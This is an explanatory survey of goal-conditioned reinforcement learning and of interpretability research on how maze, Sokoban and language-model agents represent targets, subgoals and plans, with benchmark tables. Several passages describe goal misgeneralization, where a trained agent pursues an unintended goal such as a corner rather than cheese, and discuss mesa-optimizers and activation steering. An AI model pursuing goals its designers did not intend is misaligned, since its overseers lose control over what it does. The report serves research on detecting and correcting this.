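d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

If the robot can get from the dock to the junction in 12 steps and from the junction to the desk in 30, it can get from the dock to the desk in at most 42, even if no recorded run went all the way. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys this rule, called the triangle inequality, and is 0 from any state to itself and positive between different states. Unlike an ordinary metric, it can differ between the two directions. For example, the robot may need 3 steps to leave through a fire door that opens only from the inside, but 40 to get back in.

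Myers and colleagues use a network whose output obeys the triangle inequality even before training. The network gives each state a list of numbers, and the distance from x to y depends only on the entries where x is larger than y. In a simple version, the distance is the largest drop in any entry. If the inside of the fire door is (3, 0) and the outside is (0, 40), the distance is 3 on the way out and 40 on the way back. The inequality holds for any such lists because the largest drop from x to z can never exceed the largest drop from x to y plus the largest drop from y to z.

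*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests a stricter design, in which the value is the negative straight-line distance between two embeddings. This distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent the fire door correctly, but the design helped learning on some tasks. *NFTR* (2026) uses only the inequality to measure how much of a detour a waypoint would be, even if the distances are inaccurate.

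One earlier method, quasimetric RL (QRL), combines such a network with a limit on the distance each observed step can cover. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this limit is meant for deterministic settings. If a faulty lift once took the robot straight to its goal, QRL would treat the lift as a reliable shortcut.

Temporal Metric Distillation, developed by Myers and colleagues, starts from contrastive learning on a quasimetric network and adds two constraints. The first requires the distance between a state and that same state paired with an action to be 0, because choosing an action takes no time. By the triangle inequality, a state then cannot be further from the goal than it is once the best action has been chosen. The second constraint requires the value of an action to equal the discount factor γ times the average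 value of the states it may lead to, so a lucky outcome is weighted by its probability. Myers and colleagues proved that the method finds the optimal distances if the data cover all states and actions. In their experiments, it outperformed contrastive methods in stitching tasks and earlier quasimetric methods in noisy environments.

### What the goal input contains

The form of g affects which goals the network can handle without further training. If g contains a desk's coordinates, the network can interpolate between the desks it was trained on, whereas if g is an arbitrary desk number, training on desks 4 and 6 gives no information about desk 5. The network can also interpolate between other measured quantities, such as target temperatures in a chemical plant. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues,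 2025) describes goal-conditioned learning as a way to handle many such targets with one policy.

A designer who specifies goals as coordinates has already decided which parts of the state matter. Using a complete state as the goal avoids that decision and lets any recorded state serve as a goal. But to send the delivery robot to a desk, its owner would also have to specify a battery charge and a time since the last patrol, which the network would have to learn to ignore if only the position mattered. A photograph of the desired outcome has the same problem, and also contains shadows, reflections and the position of the robot's arm.

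When a scene contains several objects, the goal can have a separate entry for each one. A network that processes every entry the same way can reuse what it learned about moving one box when moving another.

### Results on offline benchmarks

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of these methods. It is an offline benchmark, so the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. The goal is a complete state or an image, and the score is the percentage of test runs that reach it. The tasks include steering a simulated four-legged "ant" through mazes and moving cubes with a robot arm.

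The table compares five flat methods, in which a single policy heads directly for the final goal. GCBC imitates recorded actions that led to the goal. GCIQL is a form of Q-learning that avoids relying on actions absent from the data. QRL is the quasimetric method, and CRL is contrastive learning. RSIQL (Zhang, 2026, *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*) modifies GCIQL by waiving the −1 penalty for steps that precede clear progress towards the goal, as judged by a separate value function.

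| Task | GCBC | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | RSIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 29 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 93 |
| Ant, large maze | 24 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 89 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Ant, large maze, short recorded runs | 3 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 64 |
| Ant, large maze, images | 4 | 4 | 0 | 84 | 50 |
| One cube | 6 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 61 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 47 |

The RSIQL figures are Zhang's, and the rest come from Park and colleagues. Zhang's paper lists some of the older giant-maze results under the wrong methods. Over 18 OGBench tasks, RSIQL averaged 51.9 percent, compared with 20.0 for GCIQL. The gain seems to have depended on which steps were chosen, because waiving the penalty at random steps did not improve results on average in a separate test on three other tasks.

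Distant goals remain a serious problem. The ant can need about 1,000 steps to reach a goal in the giant maze, and each of the five methods failed there in at least 80 percent of runs. A simulated humanoid may need 3,000 steps in the same maze, and CRL, the best flat method Park and colleagues tested, succeeded in 3 percent of runs. Far from the goal, neighbouring states have such similar values that estimation errors can hide the difference. This is one argument for using subgoals.

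The benchmark results also confirm the expected strengths and weaknesses of contrastive and quasimetric learning. In one test, a simple point moves through a maze, and the recorded runs are so short that the agent may have to combine up to eight of them. QRL's success rate in the large maze was 84 percent, and CRL's was 0. Park and colleagues also tested a maze of the same size with teleporters that send the agent to one of several exits at random, including a dead end. With full-length recorded runs, QRL's success rate fell from 86 percent in the ordinary large maze to 4 percent with teleporters, while CRL's fell from 39 to 24 percent.

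Success rates fall steeply as objects are added, even when the goal is a precise state. GCIQL succeeded in 68 percent of tests with one cube, 40 percent with two, 3 percent with three and none with four. On a light puzzle, it solved 95 percent of tests with nine buttons but 12 percent with 24 buttons, which allow more than 16 million combinations.

Giving an agent a separate entry for each object helps it rearrange several objects, but it still often fails. In *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained flat agents to rearrange three cubes. An agent that received the state as one long list succeeded 34 percent of the time, while one that received a separate entry for each object succeeded 52 percent of the time. Without further training, the second agent succeeded 92 percent of the time with one cube but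 only 11 percent with six. If it placed each cube independently with 92 percent reliability, it would succeed with six cubes about 61 percent of the time. The time limit may explain some of the gap, since more cubes require more steps.

Among flat methods, CRL did about as well with images as with exact states in the large ant maze, while GCIQL and QRL almost always failed. But OGBench simplifies its images by colouring the maze floor to show the ant's location and making the robot arm transparent. Haramati and colleagues removed the transparency and some of the colour cues from their cube task and added a second camera view. The ordinary flat agent never succeeded at rearranging three cubes when its observations and goals were images. The agent with separate entries for objects succeeded 25 percent of the time, although it now had to obtain those entries from the images.

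## How game-playing networks hold a goal and build a plan

Unlike goal-conditioned policies, many trained agents have no input that specifies their goal. Researchers have studied two such agents in unusual detail, one that solves mazes and one that plays Sokoban. Each received only the game board as input and learned from rewards, so any internal representation of a target or plan must have formed during training.

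Both are convolutional networks, which arrange their activations in grids called channels. The network computes the value at each position of a channel by applying the same small block of weights, called a kernel, to the values around that position in an earlier layer. A channel can therefore work like a map of the board, with the activations in its top right corner describing the top right of the board.

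### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network of 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. During training, the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In later tests, where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes but headed for the top right corner in others.

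This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Training rewarded both goals almost equally, because the cheese and the corner were always close together. The delivery robot could develop the same fault if every desk in its training stood by the east windows. It might learn to take parcels to the east windows, and nobody would notice until someone ordered a delivery to the west side.

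To find out what decides between cheese and corner, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside its training area and the two routes parted at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so a forecaster who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It used three features:

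- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

On mazes not used to fit it, the model predicted correctly in 82.4 percent of cases. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was longer.

The third feature is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, but the evidence for this is weak. The model is still right in 81.7 percent of cases without the third feature. Among 13 networks trained with cheese areas of different sizes, the feature had no weight in three and the opposite sign in one. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, since accuracy drops to 75.9 percent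 without it.

The paper concludes that the network pursues several goals and that context determines which ones it pursues. The same figures would fit a single rule that adds the attraction of the cheese to that of the corner, since a weighted sum of distances describes both explanations equally well.

### Moving a target inside the network

A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. The researchers moved the cheese around a maze, looked at pictures of these channels, and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese.

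They then tested whether the agent uses these channels. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels with their values from a second maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11 percent. If the channels encoded only the cheese's position, the second figure should have been zero.

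A further test gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 channels with those from another maze and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26 percent when the other maze was chosen at random and 0.88 percent when it had the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. These averages include many squares where the agent has no real choice, so they understate any effect at the forks. Even so, the channels apparently carry a good deal of information besides the position of the cheese.

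Editing a single activation was enough to redirect the agent in some mazes. The researchers set one value in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, at the position matching a square they chose. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the agent would take each step of the direct route to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the typical probability per step was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Even at 0.695 per step, the agent would complete a 20-step route without a detour less than once in a thousand attempts. Squares near the usual path to the corner were easier targets than squares far from it. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the position of the cheese must also reach the output by other paths.

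Another experiment helps separate a target's location from the pursuit of it. The researchers recorded the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze, recorded them again without it, and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the activations while the agent moved made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In many mazes it behaved just as if the cheese were hidden. The vector also worked in a different maze, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector did not change how often the agent chose the cheese.

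All this suggests that the edit removes the information that cheese is at a certain place but leaves the tendency to approach cheese intact. The 11 channels record a location, and later layers make that location a target by turning the record into movement towards it. The experiments do not show which weights in those layers do this.

### Reading a plan from the Sokoban network

Sokoban requires more foresight than a maze. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight area. It can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

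The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design by Guez and colleagues (2019). It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and a memory that carries activations from one step to the next. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in this game would keep track of two facts about every square:

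- Agent approach direction: from which side will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- Box push direction: in which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

For each square, the answer is up, down, left, right or never. Together, these answers make up a plan, which can be drawn on the board as arrows. The true answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game had ended.

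Their smallest probe takes as input only the 32 activations at one square in one layer, and has 160 weights. The comparison probe uses the raw observation of the same square. Larger versions of both use a three-by-three block of squares. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe could be highly accurate without finding any pushes. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the real cases and few of the cases it reports are false. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores among the four directions, with activations from the middle layer.

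| Fact and area the probe sees | Network's activations | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|
| Box push direction, one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box push direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Agent approach direction, one square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The one-square comparison is a weak test, because a single square of the raw observation contains little information about where a box will go. Widening the view is more informative. It improves the probes on the raw observation a great deal but the probes on the activations very little, so the network seems to store its prediction for each square at that square.

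The probes also show the plan changing from tick to tick. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor to a target. This plan could not work, because the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the side it had to push from next. A few ticks later, the arrows followed a longer route. In another level, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could not reach any other target, and the network rerouted the other one.

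Bush and colleagues also changed levels mid-game. When they added a wall across a planned route, new arrows led around it. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the arrows switched to the shortcut in some levels but not in others. Routes from boxes to targets appeared even on boards with no agent, though in some cases the arrows later faded. These are selected examples from levels the researchers designed, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

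### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues found that the DRC network's solve rate rose by 4.7 percent when they showed it the first observation ten times before letting it move, according to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. A policy that simply matched each board to a move would gain nothing from seeing the same board again. The DRC network also often pauses for a few steps without being forced to, and its plan changes faster than usual during those pauses.

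By itself, this shows only that the network keeps computing something useful. Bush and colleagues designed levels to test whether this computation is a search. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end, and a second target at the entrance with a second box right beside it. The obvious first move is to push the second box onto the target beside it, but this seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. A search that works back from the far end would reach the problem only at the entrance, so it should take more time in longer corridors.

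The results fit this prediction. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. The probes showed the agent's planned path growing backwards from the far end during the wait. Once the path reached the entrance, the planned first move changed, and the agent pushed the nearby box out of the way instead.

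In 1,000 ordinary games, the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, or 15 ticks. The plan that the probes decoded predicted what the agent later did with steadily increasing accuracy. The benefit from waiting appeared at the same stage of training as the plans, within the first 50 million of 250 million steps.

### Steering the agent by editing its plan

The researchers reused the probes to change the agent's plan. A one-square probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding the list for "left" to a square's activations makes them look more like those of a square with a left arrow. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. They added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short path and the weights for an arrow to the first square of the long path. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent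 solved the level by the long path.

They did the same in 200 levels where one box had a short and a long route to a target. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random lists of about the same size.

| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
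| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely from one random list to another. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the short route in any way. But the gap is wide in most cases, and edits could also improve the agent's play. In another set of 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without waiting time. When Bush and colleagues added an arrow leading into the corridor, the agent could solve such levels without waiting.

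### Channels that hold paths

A probe combines all the channels of a layer, so it may put weight on some that merely happen to correlate with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the channels one by one, in a DRC network that had trained separately for 2 billion steps. They found that many channels stand for a single direction. When a "box right" channel has a high activation at some square, the agent is going to push a box right from that square. They call these path channels and sorted all 96 channels as follows:

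| Content | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent movements in one direction | 10 |
| Movements in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in total. Some cover roughly the next 10 steps and others the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel holds the first push while a long-term channel holds the second. Until the first push happens, its channel blocks the short-term channel for the second push's direction. Then the blocking stops and the second push moves into that short-term channel.

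To measure how much the agent relies on the path channels, the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute their values from the current board. This lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent, so their larger number does not explain the difference.

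Editing the channels directly also gave better control than editing through probes. The researchers changed the agent's next action in 86.3 percent of attempts with the box channels, compared with 82.5 percent with a box probe, and in 53.2 percent with the agent channels, compared with 20.7 percent with a probe. The agent channels had a lower success rate than the box channels because they affect the next action only when the agent is not pushing a box.

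### One level, step by step

Because each path channel has a clear meaning, the kernels that connect the channels are readable too. Take an open room in which the target lies two squares below and two squares to the right of a box. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with the same choice of routes. The network handles it roughly as follows:

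1. Starting points. Kernels that read the board raise the "down" and "right" activations at the box. They also raise "down" on the square above the target and "right" on the square to its left, since a push from either square would put the box on the target.
2. Extension. Other kernels copy an activation to the next square along its own line. The paths that start at the box grow forwards, and the paths that end at the target grow backwards.
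3. Turns. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction to another, so a path going down can turn right. Since the straight kernels are stronger, a path tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on.
4. Stopping. The target and any obstacles contribute negative values, which keep a path from running through them.
5. Choice. Both routes are now complete, and the box's square has high values for "down" and for "right". Kernels between the channels make each direction subtract from the others, so the strongest one suppresses its rivals.
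6. Action. The agent channels copy the winning path, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push. They add a path from the agent to the box. The last channels pick out the direction at the agent's own square, which becomes the next move.

A made-up example shows how a small lead decides the choice in step 5. Suppose that on every tick each value becomes 1.5 times itself minus 0.6 times its rival, and cannot fall below zero:

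| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0 |

The gap between the two values roughly doubles on each tick. In the real network, "down" won by the end of the second step. "Down" has a slight advantage in ties because its channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the "right" channels do. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero in another level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

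If there is a wall two squares below the box, the path going down runs into it and picks up a negative value there. The kernels that extend paths carry negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value travels back towards the box and weakens "down" at every square on the way, leaving "right" as the stronger option. The network thus prunes a dead end without a separate backtracking mechanism.

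The researchers observed such a retreat on a 20-by-20 board. A path growing backwards from the target passed a junction, turned at one wall and ran into another. It faded back to the junction, and a new path took the other branch and reached the box. When the researchers forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the dead-end path did not fade, and the finished plan went straight through the wall.

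This intervention was repeated in 512 levels, at moments when part of a path was about to fade next to a negative value. It preserved that part of the path in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. The lower rate is unsurprising because negative values in short-term channels also come from the suppression of rival directions.

Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to repair a failure. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and on much larger boards its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept 85 percent of the previous square's strength, only 9 percent would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2 would raise the 85 percent to 102 percent, and the path would no longer fade. The researchers strengthened these kernels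 without retraining the network, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level that it had failed before. The paper gives the factor as 1.2 in one place and 1.4 in another. The repair can also fail, as in a 40 by 40 level where a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

### A plan in the activations, a purpose in the weights

Researchers have identified the activations that hold a target's position in both networks, and those that hold the plan in the Sokoban network. Changing these activations changes what the agent does. But none of the channels they identified represents the goal "get every box onto a target". That goal is spread across the kernels that start paths at boxes and targets, extend them, stop them at walls and let one path suppress another.

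The network prefers short routes, which earned more in training because each step reduced the reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels encode length. The network usually chooses a shorter path because that path is the first to connect a box with a target. To test this, the researchers placed two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both paths had two squares left to go, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

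An engineer could therefore erase or redirect a single planned route. Changing a lasting preference, such as one for routes that keep boxes away from walls, would probably require retraining, as would changing the delivery robot's learned battery limit.

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to evaluate its plans. The experiment with the two planted paths suggests that the network does this, but much more crudely than by comparing expected rewards. The network has part of a model of the game, since its kernels encode where a box ends up after each push and mark some impossible moves with negative values. It clearly rejects routes that do not work, but among those that do, it seems to take whichever connects first.

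Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues (2019) introduced for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The network does search for ways to bring about a particular kind of result, and its internal criterion differs slightly from the reward used to train it. But the evidence is incomplete if a mesa-optimizer must also contain a separate representation of its objective and use it to score the alternatives. The path activations partly serve this purpose, because positive values spread from targets and negative values from obstacles, but they do not add up the reward of a whole plan. The researchers also cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan.

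### Other networks and other games

The algorithm is not specific to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more independently trained DRC networks, and all four had long-term and short-term path channels, as well as kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards. They also report the same kind of suppression between directions.

This planning may still be a product of the network's design and the game. The DRC network's memory has one position for every square of the board, and its kernels pass information between neighbouring positions, as a path-growing algorithm requires. In Sokoban, a move affects only nearby squares, and the start and end points for a search are obvious. Bush and colleagues point out that few other environments suit a two-way search so well. They also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network without the DRC's memory, and first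 probing results from a DRC agent in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Language models and other transformers have no built-in map of a board, so researchers have to look for their plans differently.

In a more recent check, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of six language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no web access. Du and Chung had divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 items: four about probing, four about how plans form and change, and three about interventions. Over three runs, the group's reports recovered an average of 8.33 items. The reports did best on probing and missed the finding that the network plans in both directions.

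This supports the original results but does not extend them to a new kind of agent, since the group studied a network from the same experimental setup. It is also not fully independent, because Chung is an author of both papers. The language models' training data may have included the 2025 paper, but memory alone can hardly explain the result, since other research systems built on the same models recovered between 6 and 19 percent of the items.

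Those weaker systems probably failed because they chose unsuitable facts to probe for early on, which hurt their later work on plans and interventions. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem because their game is played on squares, which makes a square-by-square plan easy to guess. A researcher studying a delivery robot that sees the building through a camera would first have to guess whether its network represents routes as rooms, doors, distances or something without a name. If the guess were wrong, the probes could fail even if the network had a plan.

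## How sequence models and language models represent subgoals

The Sokoban network keeps its plan on a grid that matches the board, so researchers knew where to look for it. A sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence of words or actions, usually has no such grid. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence, and each layer reads this list and adds its results to it. Researchers look for subgoals by reading or changing this running total, called the residual stream.

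When a language model controls the delivery robot, its written reasoning can provide evidence about its current subgoal, as can probes and interventions. For example, the model may write "I will fetch the key first" while the robot is on its way to the key. These three kinds of evidence may disagree. A probe may decode "key next" only because the instructions mention a key, even if changing the decoded information would not affect where the robot goes.

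### Subgoals learned from recordings of other agents

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) trained small sequence models on recordings of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*). The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or description of the task. The models learned mainly to predict the next action, but also the next observation.

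Inferring the recorded agent's goal can help such a model predict the agent's actions. For example, the delivery robot's turns at the next few junctions are easier to predict if you know that it is fetching the key than if you know only its position.

The researchers used two environments:

| | Grid world | Simulated ant |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 × 7 squares, 8 colours, 4 walls | 4 × 4 squares, 4 colours, 1 wall |
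| Action | One step in any of four directions | Forces on eight leg joints |
| Subgoal | Two particular colours in order | One colour |
| Training tasks | Three subgoals in a row | Three subgoals in a row |
| Test task | Six subgoals in a row | Four subgoals in a row |

The test tasks are longer than the training tasks, and none of their transitions from one subgoal to the next appear in the training tasks. For example, no ant in the training tasks goes straight from colour 0 to colour 1.

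In the grid world, the researchers trained linear probes to predict which of the four subgoals the recorded agent was pursuing. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would give 25 percent accuracy. The probes' accuracy rose from about 30 percent in the early layers to about 50 percent around the middle of the six-layer model, and stayed fairly high after that, except near the output of the models that had trained longest. No observer could reach 100 percent, because the first steps towards two different colours may be identical. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent's actions provided more evidence.

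### Switching a subgoal on

To find out whether they could make the model pursue a chosen subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a controller between two layers. At each step it changes the residual stream e as follows:

e ← e + Ue

Each subgoal has its own matrix U. The researchers froze the sequence model and trained these matrices on recordings labelled with the current subgoal, so that the model predicted the recorded actions well when the U for that subgoal was switched on.

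The change Ue depends on e, so the same matrix can have different effects in different situations. For example, if U adds half of the second number to the first, it turns (2, 1) into (2.5, 1), but (2, −1) into (1.5, −1). A controller for "go to red" can therefore contribute to a left turn in one place and a right turn in another.

The frozen model completed the test tasks with a high success rate when the researchers switched on the matrices in the right order, using the true labels to decide when to switch. A single matrix can hardly work out a route around walls or coordinate eight joints, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. However, the matrices were trained to steer, so the experiment does not prove that the information the probes read is what normally controls the model's behavior.

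Control worked best near the middle of the model, although the probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. The researchers attribute this to the model needing several layers to turn a subgoal such as "go to red" into a particular action, with too few layers left near the output.

### Finding subgoals without labels

Real recordings rarely come with labelled subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a metacontroller, a second network that learns which controllers to use and when to change them. At each step it does the following:

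1. It reads the residual stream in the middle of the frozen model.
2. It proposes a new code, a list of eight numbers.
3. A switching unit outputs β, a number between 0 and 1, and the metacontroller mixes the new code with the old one: code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous code.
4. A decoder turns the resulting code into a matrix U, which changes the residual stream as before.

With β near 0 the metacontroller keeps its current code, and with β near 1 it replaces it.

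During this training, the metacontroller sees the whole recording, including the future, because an agent's purpose often becomes clear only once the agent reaches its goal. The codes could therefore simply pass each coming action to the model. To prevent this, the training objective adds a penalty to the usual prediction error that grows as the distribution of proposed codes departs from a standard random distribution. This limits how much information about the future the codes can carry.

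For a range of penalty strengths, β settled close to 0 or 1 and jumped to 1 when the recorded agent moved on to its next subgoal, even though the objective includes no reward for rare switching and no subgoal labels. This pattern depended on freezing the sequence model. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start.

The individual codes steered the ant less reliably than this timing might suggest. The researchers collected codes that had been active when an ant reached a certain colour, then switched them on in new situations. Doing so partway through a run raised the rate of reaching the chosen colour from 23 to 36 percent. For the move from colour 0 to colour 1, which was absent from training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. The codes affected where the ant went, but it still missed the chosen colour most of the time,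 perhaps partly because the codes came from random samples.

### Reinforcement learning on the codes

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy that chooses codes instead of moves, a method they call internal RL. The policy picks a code, the frozen model acts under it until the switching unit signals a change, and the policy picks again. A code with its learned stopping point works much like an option.

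The reward was 1 for visiting all the colours in order and 0 otherwise, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the run. When the pretrained model chose its own moves, it succeeded roughly once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no rewards to work with. Choosing codes instead of moves makes the search far smaller. If every code reliably led to one of the four grid-world subgoals, six random choices would all be correct once in 4,096 attempts on average.

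Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments. Four alternatives failed to learn the tasks within a million episodes:

- reinforcement learning on the pretrained model's individual moves
- CompILE, an earlier method that also looks for subgoals in unlabelled recordings
- internal RL with a metacontroller that chose a new code at every step
- internal RL with a metacontroller trained together with the sequence model

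The version that chose a new code at every step succeeded fairly often at first but did not improve. With so many choices in each run, it is hard to tell which ones led to the reward. Switching codes rarely therefore helps the agent both find successes and learn from them.

These results come from 10 pretrained models with three metacontrollers each. For the ant, the researchers report success relative to that of the expert that produced the recordings, and the expert completed only 70 percent of the test runs. They also warn that the setting is controlled. They built every task from a few reusable subgoals, the structure the metacontroller is designed to find, whereas a language model's training text has no such fixed set.

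### A language model that goes for a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in a grid world written as text. At each step the model receives the full map, reasons in words, and outputs one move towards the goal square.

In one version of the task, a locked door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch a key first. The agent succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal, so it can evidently handle a subgoal that the task requires.

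The researchers then removed the door and left the key in place. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Only 2.8 percent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 percent of those went towards the key. That 75 percent should be compared with the rate for random wrong moves, which would also often bring the agent closer to the key.

In another version, the agent could take either of two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. Its success rate was 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent in the same grids without a key.

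Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal does not always override this association. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and told the agent to get the key if a door blocked its path. Either way, the agent sometimes treated the key like a subgoal even though the key did not help it reach the goal.

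### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

To see what the model represents, the researchers recorded its activations just before and just after it reasoned. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Running the probe on every square gives a decoded map.

A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, classified about 70 percent of squares correctly overall. On 11 by 11 grids it classified 75.7 percent correctly, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe found most agents and goals but also mislabelled neighbouring squares as containing them. Its best estimate of either position was off by less than two steps on average, even on 15 by 15 grids.

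The researchers conclude that the model encodes a rough map nonlinearly. But the nonlinear probe may have computed part of the map itself. The prompt also contains the full map, so the activations would likely contain some trace of it.

They also checked whether the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent were, compared with about 87 percent on the true map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true map, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded one, which could mean that the agent was acting sensibly on a wrong belief. But the true map explains its moves better overall, so many of the errors in the decoded map probably come from the probe.

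For plans, the researchers trained small transformers to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations. The probe had to output all ten at once, so that it could not use its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. The version with two layers worked best:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares classified correctly on the map | 75% | 60% | – |
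| First move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |

Before reasoning, the first five moves were all correct in 7.3 percent of cases and the first seven in 3.8 percent. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1 percent of the time, but a probe that decoded only the goal's rough location could easily beat that, because routes often continue in one direction.

Activations from after the reasoning gave better predictions than activations from before it for sequences of up to four moves, but worse predictions for longer sequences. The researchers infer that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next action. This would suit the task, because the agent receives a new map after every move and can plan again.

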